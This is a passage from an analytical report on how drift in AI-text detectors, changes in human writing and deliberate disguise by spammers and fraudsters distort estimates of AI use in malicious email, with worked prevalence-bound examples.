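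These jumps may explain why other studies disagree. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) found that detectors trained on one GPT model often worked well on related GPT models. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) found that both trained and training-free detectors were brittle on unfamiliar models. Both results are possible if most successive models are similar and a few are not.

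Detectors can also fail on text from older models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on text from the three latest OpenAI versions, and these caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Updating a detector by replacing its old training texts with new ones can therefore make it miss text from people who still use an old model.

#### Vocabulary distance

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that detection carries over between two models when they favour the same words. To test this, they counted how often each version used each word and compared the resulting distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

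$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average, over the words that $P$ produces, of the base-2 logarithm of $P$'s probability divided by $M$'s. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. If one model chose "delve" and "explore" equally often and its successor chose "delve" 10% of the time and "explore" 90%, the divergence over these two words would be about 0.15.

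Across all 253 pairs of versions, detection tended to be worse when the divergence was larger (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their closest predecessor's. This is only an association, but an analyst can calculate the divergence from a sample of a new model's output before knowing whether any criminal uses it. The collapse also occurred with a detector that used only word frequencies, which suggests the mixture estimator has the same weakness.

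Individual marker words show the turnover more plainly. Zamaraeva and colleagues had LLMs write papers from 2019 abstracts. GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words, slightly less often than the human authors (0.11), while GPT-5.6-sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6-sol 1.98 times. A list of markers chosen by comparing people with GPT-4o would have left out "rather than", which became one of the clearest markers two years later. Lee found that the set of marker words in the Korean abstracts also turned over between 2025 and 2026, in step with model generations.

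#### The cost of covering every model

One remedy is to run a separate detector for every version and flag a text if any detector does. In the 23-version study, this caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and a larger share of every other version's, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If 23 detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and made independent mistakes, together they would flag 20.6% of human texts ($1 - 0.99^{23}$). The actual figure was lower because the detectors' mistakes partly overlapped.

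A false positive rate of 11.9% makes the combination useless for judging individual authors. A prevalence estimate can correct for it, but only while the rate stays at 11.9%.

A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions made the opposite tradeoff, flagging only 0.8% of human abstracts but missing 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them. Its median miss rate was much lower, at 2.8%, so its overall sensitivity depended on the mix of models people used, which someone studying spam would have to guess.

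Commercial detectors have a similar problem. Version 3.3.2 of Pangram flagged just one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, and its misses had no significant relationship with release date. It also missed 45% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences, so changes in subject matter could alter its sensitivity too. (The company retired this version in September 2026. An analyst who had used it for a time series could no longer run it on new texts.)

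### A decline that never happened

Suppose that 40% of the spam a company receives each month involves AI, and its detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 40% of the spam. Then the senders switch to a new model for reasons unrelated to detection, and the detector catches only 27% of what that model writes, which is about the detection rate for GPT-5.

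| Spammers' models | Sensitivity | True AI share | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use the old model | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| Half have switched | 63% | 40% | 26% |
| All have switched | 27% | 40% | 11% |
| All have switched to a model like Muse-Glimmer | 4% | 40% | 2% |

On a chart, this would look as if abusers had tried AI and given it up. A real drop in AI use to about 11%, with the detector still working, would produce the same flagged share. Because senders switch at different times, the false decline could also lack the sudden break that might alert an analyst.

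The Rogan-Gladen correction does not help an analyst who still assumes the old sensitivity, because it turns the flagged share of 11.4% into (11.4 − 1)/(99 − 1), or 10.6%. With the new sensitivity, the same formula gives the correct 40%.

Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on abstracts by GPT-5.4 after the model's release in March 2026. Pangram labelled only 34% of them as fully or partly AI-written, though it was nearly perfect on older models. It did much better after an update in May. A monthly chart of the share of texts Pangram labelled as AI-written could therefore have dipped in the spring as people moved to GPT-5.4, then jumped after the update. The size of the dip is uncertain, since the company reported at the time that Pangram caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or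 their prompts may explain the difference.

Scoring an entire archive with the newest detector creates the reverse problem. Suppose 40% of messages involved AI in both 2023 and 2026, but the senders moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. A detector trained only on GPT-5.6 would flag about 1% of the 2023 messages and 40% of the 2026 ones, so AI use would appear to have risen sharply when it had not changed.

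To check whether a drop in flagged spam reflects a real change, the company could have the current popular models rewrite a fixed set of old spam each month and measure how many of the rewrites its detector catches. If the detector catches fewer rewrites at the same time as flagged spam drops, that would suggest the detector is the cause. The test can't measure the detector's exact sensitivity, because nobody knows how spammers prompt their models, but it would probably reveal a collapse as large as those at GPT-5 or Muse-Glimmer.

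### The rise and fall of marker words

Marker words have gone through the same cycle in published writing. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. They counted 17 marker words taken from an earlier study of scientific abstracts. By 2024, 11 of the 17 were more than twice as frequent as in 2021 and 2022, while five ordinary connecting words had stayed flat or declined. In 2026, only six of the 17 were still more than twice as frequent as in 2021 and 2022.

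"Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. An excess-vocabulary estimate based on this word alone would suggest that AI use had risen and then disappeared within four years. "Underscore" went from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23, so an estimate based on it would still be rising. The 2024 jump was about as large in papers that never mentioned language models, so quotations from chatbots can't explain it.

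The two main explanations for the decline of words like "delve" are that writers removed them after learning they were signs of AI, and that newer models used them less. Geng and Trotta (2025) favour the first in *Human-LLM Coevolution*. In arXiv abstracts, "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, soon after researchers had named them as typical of ChatGPT. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which was not released until May. The use of "significant", a common word that attracts little suspicion, kept rising.

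Avoidance is unlikely to explain all of the decline. "Underscore" was on the published lists too, yet CHI authors used it more in 2026 than in 2024. The models also changed. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly each model favoured particular words when editing human texts, and found that GPT-5's preference for "delve" was much weaker than that of earlier GPT models. Avoidance probably started the decline and new models continued it. Either one lowers the share of AI-involved texts that contain the marker, so the cause hardly matters for a prevalence estimate.

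Removing a few well-known LLM words from a text does not remove the rest of the LLM's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited LLM drafts to match their personal style. The edited texts moved closer to the participants' own writing but were still more similar to LLM text than to what the participants wrote unaided. Each participant's edited texts also resembled other participants' edited texts more than that participant's unaided writing. A detector that uses many features may therefore still work after the well-known words are gone.

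Human text also does not regain its old style once an LLM has edited it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and LLM revisions of essays made in response to the same expert feedback. The LLMs moved the essays far from both the original drafts and the human revisions. This leaves a signal for detectors even in texts that people first wrote, at least as long as the editing models keep making the same kinds of changes.

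Some people may be moving away from LLM style. *Writing in Symbiosis* (Doshi and Li, 2025) measured how much easier a text was to predict for a recent model than for one trained only on older text, using Discord messages and computer science papers from 2021 to 2024. The gap widened by 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers by mid-2023, then narrowed by 18% and 12% from its peak. Of 2,100 Discord users, 18% moved towards the newer style and 21% kept or strengthened their older one. Doshi and Li interpret the reversal as deliberate avoidance, but they did not ask the writers, and changes in models or conversation could produce the same pattern.

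### Are people starting to write like LLMs?

If people adopt LLM vocabulary in their own writing, the false positive rate rises. Researchers can't easily tell from written text whether this has happened, since an LLM may have been involved in any recent document. They have therefore turned to unscripted speech.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 1,326 episodes of conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, about 22 million words. Of 20 words associated with LLMs, 14 became more common and six less common, and the overall rise was moderate but statistically significant. A comparison group of synonyms showed no significant change. Only five of the 14 increases were individually significant, while "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly.

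Yakura and colleagues had far more data, with 737,083 hours of conversation. For each word they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other words that tracked its frequency before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcasts than its control predicted. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. But "delve" then fell to 15% below its control, and to 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects.

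They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot was told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot, but it measured the effect only minutes later. People also pick up words from each other.

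Borrowing seems to change word frequencies much less than direct LLM use does. In Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, "delve" became about 1.5 times as frequent, compared with nine times as frequent at CHI between 2022 and 2024. But even modest borrowing can distort an estimate. In the earlier example of a single marker word, a 1.5-fold rise in people's own use lowered the correct estimate from 30% to 22%. If people had begun to avoid the word, as the later podcasts suggest, the estimate would be too low.

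Kosch and colleagues found some evidence that CHI papers are not all becoming alike. Vocabulary within papers became more varied, with one length-adjusted measure rising 19% from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026, and sentence lengths became no more uniform. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers rose slightly from 2021 to 2025 and returned to its old level in 2026. These results are weaker evidence on whether the papers have moved towards LLM style. Shan, Lee and Hao found that fully AI-generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text, so one would expect more variety if LLMs had written more of the papers.

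### Change without LLMs, and why old controls age

Some changes in writing that look like signs of AI began before LLMs. At CHI, the Flesch Reading Ease score slipped from between 35 and 40 in the conference's first 25 years to 32.3 in 2020, then fell every year to 18.6 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues estimate that words began to lengthen noticeably in 2021 or 2022. The first authors who could have used ChatGPT submitted their papers in September 2023, for the 2024 conference, so LLMs may have sped up the trend but did not start it. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and the number of papers grew from 637 in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors.

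Some apparent trends came from formatting, not from changes in writing. An early version of the phrase analysis showed a decline in shared phrases caused by the publisher's copyright notice, which the extraction software had picked up in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020. The em dash rate was zero in several early years because of how the publisher had scanned those volumes. Spam archives probably contain many similar artefacts, since email programs, legal footers and filtering software all change over time.

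Such changes make old negative controls less and less representative. Ren and colleagues measured the effect by treating 2010 as the year LLMs arrived. They trained detectors on abstracts from that year and tested them on human abstracts up to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The mixture estimator's figure for the AI share of sentences rose from 2.3% for 2010 to 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was close to zero in both years. One of their classifiers correctly classified 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020.

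This is probably because both the LLMs and the later authors had absorbed ten more years of language. A word that became popular in 2016 would be rare in the 2010 controls and common in LLM text, so human writing from 2020 that used it would look machine-written. In 2026, controls from before ChatGPT are at least four years old.

A rising false positive rate can create a false rise in the estimated AI share. Suppose the true AI share of a collection is 10% in both 2021 and 2026, the detector's sensitivity is 90%, and its false positive rate drifts from 2% to 8%. The flagged share rises from 10.8% to 16.2%. If the analyst still corrects with the old false positive rate, the corrected estimate rises from 10% to 16%. For the same reason, Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages fell when they let the false positive rate drift freely.

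Fresh human-written controls are hard to obtain. Researchers could pay people to write new texts and make sure they don't use an LLM, but paid writers would not write quite like the population under study. The problem is worse for fraud, because researchers can't commission genuine scams from criminals. But an analyst could use spam archives to run a version of Ren and colleagues' simulation, calibrating a detector on spam from 2016 and running it on spam from 2017 to 2021 to see how fast the false positive rate grows. If it grows by one percentage point a year, a rate measured on 2021 spam is probably about five points too low for 2026. Because scam stories change so often, the drift could well be larger than in the abstracts.

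### What recalibration and adaptation can repair

When a new model comes out, its text is easy to obtain, and retraining on it nearly always restores detection (the median for detectors kept fully up to date is 99.3%). Delay and coverage remain problems. In the GPT-5.4 case, the improvement took about two months. Each update also needs testing on both old and new models, and results from before and after it aren't directly comparable unless the analyst re-scores the old texts. Recalibration doesn't account for changes in human writing, because the human controls still date from before ChatGPT.

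Test-time adaptation tries to avoid the need for labelled examples of new models. The method of Ren and colleagues uses the unlabelled texts under study, on the reasoning that many people using the same LLM produce similar texts, which stand out as a group even if none of them is suspicious alone. The detector starts with texts known to be human, $H$, and the unlabelled collection, $U$, and looks for a classifier $c$ that solves

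$$\min_c\; P_U\big(c(x)=\text{human}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_H\big(c(x)=\text{human}\big)=1.$$

The detector must accept all the known human texts and as few of the unlabelled ones as possible. If human writing has stayed the same, the human texts in the unlabelled collection resemble the known ones, so the detector accepts them. It flags any text it can separate from the known human ones, whichever model wrote it. On abstracts by LLMs missing from a conventional detector's training data, this method did about as well as a conventional detector trained on the right model.

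The method's weak point is its assumption that human writing has not changed since the controls were written. If it has, new human texts will also differ from the known ones, and the classifier may flag them. Ren and colleagues therefore tried the reverse, starting from known LLM texts instead of known human ones. This recognised about 90% of human sentences in both 2010 and 2020, but it was worse at catching LLM text. Each version needs either human or LLM writing to stay stable, and in abusive text both change. Repeated templates are also a problem, because a new human-written one sent 2,000 times would form a group unlike the old controls, which the method treats as a sign of AI. Grouping near-duplicates first would reduce this risk, though a human-written script that many senders reword would remain a problem.

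Other researchers recommend features that depend less on which words are in fashion. Geng and Trotta suggest tracking common words, including ones that LLMs use less than people do, such as "is" and "are", because authors are less likely to notice them. Hubarava and Ineichen recommend monitoring many features at once, since the shifts to longer words and shallower sentences in the preprint abstracts they studied lasted while "delve" faded. In CHI conference papers, the frequencies of 157 function words such as "of" and "the" distinguished papers from before and after 2024 with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.58 for a split at 2014.

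Features like these stay useful longer than "delve" and are harder to confuse with a change of topic, but slow changes in human writing affect them more, as the CHI readability scores show. The function-word test shows that writing changed around 2024, but not how much of the change came from LLMs. Such features are best for checking trends. If use of "delve" collapses while word length, sentence structure and function words keep following their new trends, people have probably not stopped using LLMs. Estimating a percentage from these features would still require knowing how people would write today without LLMs, which no archive can show.

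## When abusers adapt

Detectors can lose accuracy as models and writing styles change, even when nobody tries to evade them. Some writers also rewrite AI text to avoid detection, which can sharply lower detection rates. In a test by Karr and colleagues, two commercial detectors flagged fewer than 4% of AI-made texts after rewriting. Estimates of how common AI use is therefore depend on how many spammers, fraudsters and propagandists disguise it.

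### Undetected texts are not a random sample

When a new LLM lowers a detector's sensitivity, the loss affects everyone who uses that model, and analysts can measure it by running the detector on the model's output. The effect of deliberate disguise is harder to measure, because the undetected texts come mostly from the people with the most reason to hide, and analysts have no labelled examples of them. The AI-written messages that are discovered come from careless senders, so sensitivity measured on those messages will overstate how well the detector catches the rest.

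Hiding AI use can reverse a comparison between two kinds of abuse. Suppose a detector has no false positives and catches 90% of AI texts from senders who don't hide their AI use, but only 10% from senders who do.

| | Bulk spam | Targeted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| True AI share | 30% | 60% |
| Share of AI texts whose senders hide it | 0% | 75% |
| Overall sensitivity | 90% | 30% |
| Flagged share | 27% | 18% |

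An analyst who assumes 90% sensitivity for both spam and fraud will report AI shares of 30% and 20%, respectively, even though AI use is twice as common in the fraud as in the spam.

Adaptation can also remove texts from the collection altogether. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) drew on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, sites where criminal groups run large-scale online fraud. One quoted account describes persuading targets to move from WeChat to QQ, another Chinese messaging service, because WeChat had strict rules. WeChat's archive would then contain the opening messages but not the later conversation. The insiders also used LLMs to translate, which would be useful in those later conversations.

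### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, a principle from financial policy, predicts that people will adapt to any measure that affects them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) quotes its usual form: "Once a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Strategic Classification* (2015) models the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant knows the rule and can, with some effort, change his features to be accepted, but the Jury wants to judge him by his original ones. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) shows that if the Jury knew exactly how each person would respond, gaming the rule would not, in principle, reduce accuracy. For example, if every candidate can use a trick to add ten points to a test score, raising the pass mark by ten points restores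 the original result. Fraud analysts can't make this correction because they don't know how much effort each sender will make, and some senders make none.

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, applied this approach to writers who can use an LLM. Each writer chooses the share $\alpha$ of the work to give to the LLM, then edits the result into a final text $z$, to maximise

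$$U = Q(z) - \beta\,\mathbf{1}[z_1 > \nu] - \gamma(1-\alpha) - C.$$

Here $Q(z)$ is the quality of the text, $z_1$ is the feature that the detector measures, and $\beta$ is the penalty for exceeding the detector's threshold $\nu$. The last two terms are the extra cost of writing by hand and the cost of editing.

In this model, introducing a detector never raises the detected feature, but it can raise LLM use. Suppose a writer's own text has 2 units of the feature and an LLM's has 5, and each unit lowers the text's score by one point. The LLM's better arguments add 2.8 points, and writing by hand doesn't lower the score. Without a detector, the writer's own text scores −2 and the LLM's −2.2, so the writer doesn't use the LLM. A detector with a severe penalty then forces the writer to cut the feature to 1 unit in whichever text they use. If that editing takes 2 points off the score of the writer's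 own text and 4.5 off the LLM's, the scores become −3 and −2.7. The writer switches to the LLM, so AI use goes from zero to 100% even though the detected feature has halved.

This can't happen in the model if editing is impossible or if the detected feature makes texts better. The model also assumes that writers know the exact threshold, which few fraudsters would. Still, it shows that a detected feature can become less common without AI use falling.

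#### Evidence from published markers

The clearest evidence that publishing an indicator weakens it comes from academic writing. Geng and Trotta used citation counts to compare how much attention different lists of LLM words had received. Two papers had 87 and 58 citations, and they listed words such as "intricate" and "realm", which later became less common. Geng and Trotta's own earlier paper had 11 citations, and it listed "significant", which kept spreading. This fits the idea that authors dropped the words they had heard about.

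Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for the same pattern without starting from a list. They sampled 3,000 computer science abstracts a month from arXiv for 2013 to 2025 and found the 100 words whose frequency changed most in each of nine three-year windows. Far more style words rose and then fell in frequency in the window from 2022 to 2025 than in any earlier one. The researchers make no claim about the cause.

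Kosch and colleagues found that, of the 11 marker words that had more than doubled in frequency in CHI conference papers by 2024, seven were below their pre-ChatGPT level by 2026. If LLMs had only stopped overusing these words, their frequency should have returned to roughly the old level. The drop below that level suggests that some people now avoid the words in their own writing, or that newer models use them less than people do.

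Security companies that publish the features they use to identify AI text therefore risk making them less useful. Withholding some features would keep them useful for longer, but outsiders could no longer check the estimates.

### Bad writing on purpose

Fraudsters chose the quality of their text strategically long before LLMs. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, tried to explain why so many scam emails tell implausible stories. In one online catalogue, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although many readers associate Nigeria with scams.

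Herley's explanation is that sending the first email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with people who reply takes work. Let $G$ be the net gain from a victim who pays, $C$ the cost of dealing with someone who never does, and $d$ the share of people who would pay. Corresponding with everyone who replies is profitable only if

$$dG > (1-d)\,C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d > \frac{C}{G+C}.$$

With a gain of $2,000 and a cost of $50, at least 2.4% of the people who reply have to pay. An outlandish story puts off most people who would have become suspicious later anyway. The figures in this example are invented:

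| Wording | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit at $50 per other reply | Profit at $1 per other reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 2,000 | 12 | −$75,400 | $22,012 |
| Outlandish | 100 | 8 | $11,400 | $15,908 |

The plausible email brings in more victims but loses money because the scammer spends so much time answering people who won't fall for the scam. In the last column, answering a reply costs very little, so the plausible email is more profitable.

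LLMs could reduce the work of corresponding with targets. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers, probably based in Cambodia, who pasted in messages they had apparently received from targets and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation as a fake investment expert. If this makes correspondence much less work, scammers have a reason to write more plausible opening emails, even if they write those emails by hand. An analyst who sees the opening emails improve might correctly suspect AI but look for it in those emails instead of the later correspondence. A crude email is equally weak evidence of a human writer, since a scammer can ask an LLM for one.

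Herley's argument is a model of incentives, and he did not test it on scammers. The security blog flyingpenguin, in a post with the same title, cites an analysis of scam emails whose author said the victims had mainly been well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors and bankers. That counts against the idea that the emails select naive people, though educated people can be gullible about money. Even if Herley is wrong about the motive, spelling mistakes and strange stories don't show how well a sender can write.

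*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of scam text messages that phone users reported, argues that scammers who want to reach many people should keep their messages simple, because not everyone can follow complex sentences. The fog index, a measure of reading difficulty, did not differ significantly between types of scam.

### Who has a reason to hide AI use

**Bulk spammers** need cheap messages that get past spam filters. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports on a study of one company's spam. The study's lead author told Shein that evading spam filters was one of attackers' main uses of AI. They also used it to test variations of the same message. Neither use requires spammers to hide the AI involvement, because a filter can block a message whether or not AI wrote it. Detectors flagged much of the spam as AI-generated, which suggests that many spammers weren't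 hiding their AI use or weren't succeeding. Their incentives would change if filters started to treat signs of AI as signs of spam. A feature that analysts use only to count AI-generated emails may therefore stay valid longer than one that filters also use to block emails.

**Targeted fraudsters** have more to lose if a message looks artificial. An email that impersonates a finance director has to sound like that person, and imitating someone's style can remove signs of AI even if the sender has never heard of detectors. These fraudsters also send fewer messages, so they can spend more time on each one.

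**State-backed propagandists** want readers to believe that independent people wrote the posts. Signs of AI can expose an account, which can lead investigators to others. Some campaigns may still accept the risk, since a propaganda office that has to deliver thousands of posts a month may care more about volume than about detection.

#### What abusers do in practice

There is little direct evidence, and much of it comes from LLM companies that have banned abusive users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that one scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, or apparently removed them by hand before publishing. People had been discussing em dashes online as a sign of AI for months, and OpenAI concludes that the scammers knew about the discussion. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024 and presents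 this as its most notable case.

Accounts whose activity was consistent with Chinese intelligence priorities used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages. They often asked it to adjust the tone or use regional vocabulary, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. Most requests from scammers were for simple tasks such as translation.

OpenAI's reports can show that abusers adapt, but not how common this is. The company sees only people who use its models, and some of them also use other companies' models. The users who hide best are the least likely to appear in a report about banned accounts.

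Fraudsters' discussions reveal little about concealment. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorted discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages of fraud. Most of the talk about AI concerned building up capabilities. Carrying out the fraud and extracting the money together had only 8 AI-related events, out of more than 1,000. The study suggests that people building tools now treat AI as routine, so a lack of discussion doesn't establish a lack of use.

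### Reporting a range

If nobody knows how many senders hide their AI use, an analyst can still report which AI shares are compatible with the evidence. Suppose a detector flags 14% of a collection. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives these shares:

| Sensitivity | AI share if the false positive rate is 1% | AI share if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 10% |
| 70% | 19% | 14% |
| 40% | 33% | 26% |
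| 20% | 68% | 60% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the same 14% can mean that AI was involved in about one message in seven or in two thirds of them. In general, if the sensitivity lies between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, the false positive rate lies between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and the flagged share $q$ is above the highest false positive rate and below the lowest sensitivity, then

$$\frac{q-f_{\max}}{s_{\max}-f_{\max}} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{q-f_{\min}}{s_{\min}-f_{\min}}.$$

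Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, applied this kind of reasoning to early Covid-19 data. He assumed that the tests caught between 70% and 95% of infections, a range the medical literature supported. With the same range and a false positive rate of 1%, the AI share in the example is between 14% and 19%. But no literature supports a minimum sensitivity of 70% for text by people trying to hide AI use. If the sensitivity could be as low as 14%, the upper limit on the AI share is 100%.

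Extra information can narrow the range of possible AI shares. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that bounds on prevalence become too wide if analysts treat a test's two error rates as unrelated when the data connect them. Suppose a gang's seized files show that an LLM wrote half of its messages, but not which ones, and a detector flags 33% of them. The sensitivity and the false positive rate must then add up to 66%, so the higher one is, the lower the other. If the false positive rate is between 1% and 6%, the sensitivity is between 60% and 65%. For a new collection with the same error rates and 14% flagged, the AI share is between 15% and 20%. Ignoring the connection would give 14% to 22%.

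Stoye also allows for untested people, who correspond to messages that nobody collected. If a company's filter catches 80% of fraud emails and 14% to 19% of those involved AI, the share among all fraud emails could be from 11% to 35%, because AI might have been involved in none or all of the missing ones. If the missing emails are at least as likely to involve AI as the caught ones, perhaps because well-disguised emails also get past the filter, the lower limit returns to 14%.

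A range also helps in judging claims that AI use is rare. The spam study estimated that AI wrote at least 14% of business email compromise messages, and the professor who co-led it told Channel Insider that people still wrote the "vast majority" of them. If the detector flagged 14% of the messages and had a 1% false positive rate, people wrote most of the messages only if it caught more than 27% of the AI-written ones, and more than 80% of the messages only if it caught more than 66%. Both are plausible, but a minimum estimate of AI use can't establish either.

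Trends in the flagged share also depend on the detector's sensitivity. If the flagged share rises from 5% to 14%, the false positive rate is 1% and the sensitivity stays between 50% and 95%, the AI share rises from between 4% and 8% to between 14% and 27%. The ranges don't overlap, so the rise is real. If the sensitivity could be as low as 20%, the ranges are 4% to 21% and 14% to 68%, which overlap, so the rise may not be real. Knowing how senders are adapting would help. If they have only become better at hiding AI use, the true rise is larger than it looks. A fall in the flagged share could mean less AI use or more hiding.

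#### When a lower bound fails

As in the arXiv study, an estimate corrected for false positives is a lower bound if it assumes that the detector catches every AI text. If the detector flags 14% of texts and has a false positive rate of 1%, the bound is (14 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 13%. Any AI texts that evade the detector make the true share higher.

The bound fails if the false positive rate is higher than assumed. Analysts of text can't assume that there are no false positives, as Stoye could for Covid tests. If the rate is 8% and the sensitivity is 95%, the AI share is (14 − 8)/(95 − 8), or 7%, about half of the supposed minimum. Analysts who respond to disguised text by lowering the detector's threshold make this error more likely unless they remeasure the false positive rate.

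A careful report would state the condition with the number: "AI was involved in at least 13% of the emails we blocked in April, assuming our detector flags no more than 1% of human-written ones." It would explain how the company measured the 1%, and give an upper limit only if it has evidence about the messages that senders tried to disguise.

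## Estimates of AI use in spam, fraud and propaganda

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI writes about half of spam. The study, by researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks, was the first large-scale measurement of its kind. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor on the team, said in Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers* that the measurement is difficult because researchers see the attack but not how the attacker produced it.

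### The spam and BEC study

Hao and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready* (2026), an interview with Cidon, gives the number as "millions". The team treated emails from the first ten months, before ChatGPT's release, as human-written.

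The team ran three detection methods on the whole collection. They used emails from before ChatGPT as negative controls and a varied set of emails they had generated with LLMs to measure how much AI text each method caught.

All three methods indicated that attackers' use of LLMs had risen since ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. The headline figures come from the most precise method, whose flags were most often correct. Its minimum estimates of the AI share in April 2025 were about 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise (BEC).

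Because the three detectors agree, the rise is unlikely to come from a quirk of one of them. But they shared the same human controls, so if human-written spam changed after 2022, all three estimates could have shifted in the same direction.

The increase was also less smooth than "steady" suggests. Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* describes a continual rise until early 2024, a jump in March 2024, and fluctuations from July. The jump fits better with a few large senders switching to LLMs at once than with thousands of spammers adopting them independently, which would probably produce a smoother curve. If a few large senders did cause the jump, any single month's figure depends on which campaigns were running. An average over several months would be a better summary than April 2025 alone.

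#### How much the error rates matter

The table applies the Rogan-Gladen correction, treating 51% and 14% as the shares flagged. The columns for 100% sensitivity give the lower bounds.

| False positive rate | Spam, sensitivity 100% | BEC, sensitivity 100% | Spam, sensitivity 70% | BEC, sensitivity 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 13% | 72% | 19% |
| 5% | 48% | 9% | 71% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 4% | 68% | 7% |
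| 14% | 43% | 0% | 66% | 0% |

Even if the detector wrongly flagged one in ten human-written emails, AI would still have been involved in at least 46% of the spam. The same error rate would account for most of the business email compromise (BEC) estimate, so that estimate needs a false positive rate measured on BEC emails.

By April 2025, the newest controls were 29 months old. The controls also cover only ten months, so they can't show how much the false positive rate varies from year to year.

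#### One company's filters

The study covers only emails that Barracuda caught. Let $c_H$ be the share of human-written spam that the filter catches and $c_A$ the share of AI-written spam. If $p$ is the AI share of all the spam sent to Barracuda's customers and $p_c$ the AI share of the caught spam, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}\times\frac{c_H}{c_A}.$$

If the filter catches 99% of human-written spam but only 60% of AI-written spam, and 51% of the spam it catches is AI-written, then 63% of all spam is AI-written. If the catch rates are reversed, the overall share is 39%.

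The estimate could be too low or too high. Barracuda argues in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* that polished language probably helps malicious emails get past filters, which would make the estimate too low. But in *The email Turing Test* (2024), Barracuda wrote that recognising machine-written email could help a spam filter, and that its research group was building a detector for this. A filter that blocks emails for their AI style will raise the share of AI text in the archive of blocked mail, which would make the estimate too high. If a company switched on such a feature halfway through a study, the measured AI share would rise without any change in what spammers send.

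Barracuda's own account of the study drops the words "at least" and extends the figure to "the average junk/spam folder". The data don't support that extension, because the emails went to one security company's customers, mostly in countries where English is widely spoken. Spammers who aren't fluent in English have more reason to use an LLM when writing to those recipients than to people who share their language, so the share could well be lower elsewhere.

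Greenberg gives 51% as the share of "all malicious and spam emails", much as the OECD summary did. That would apply the spam figure to BEC as well. If a fifth of the emails were BEC, the minimum for spam and BEC combined would be 44%.

#### Reworded copies

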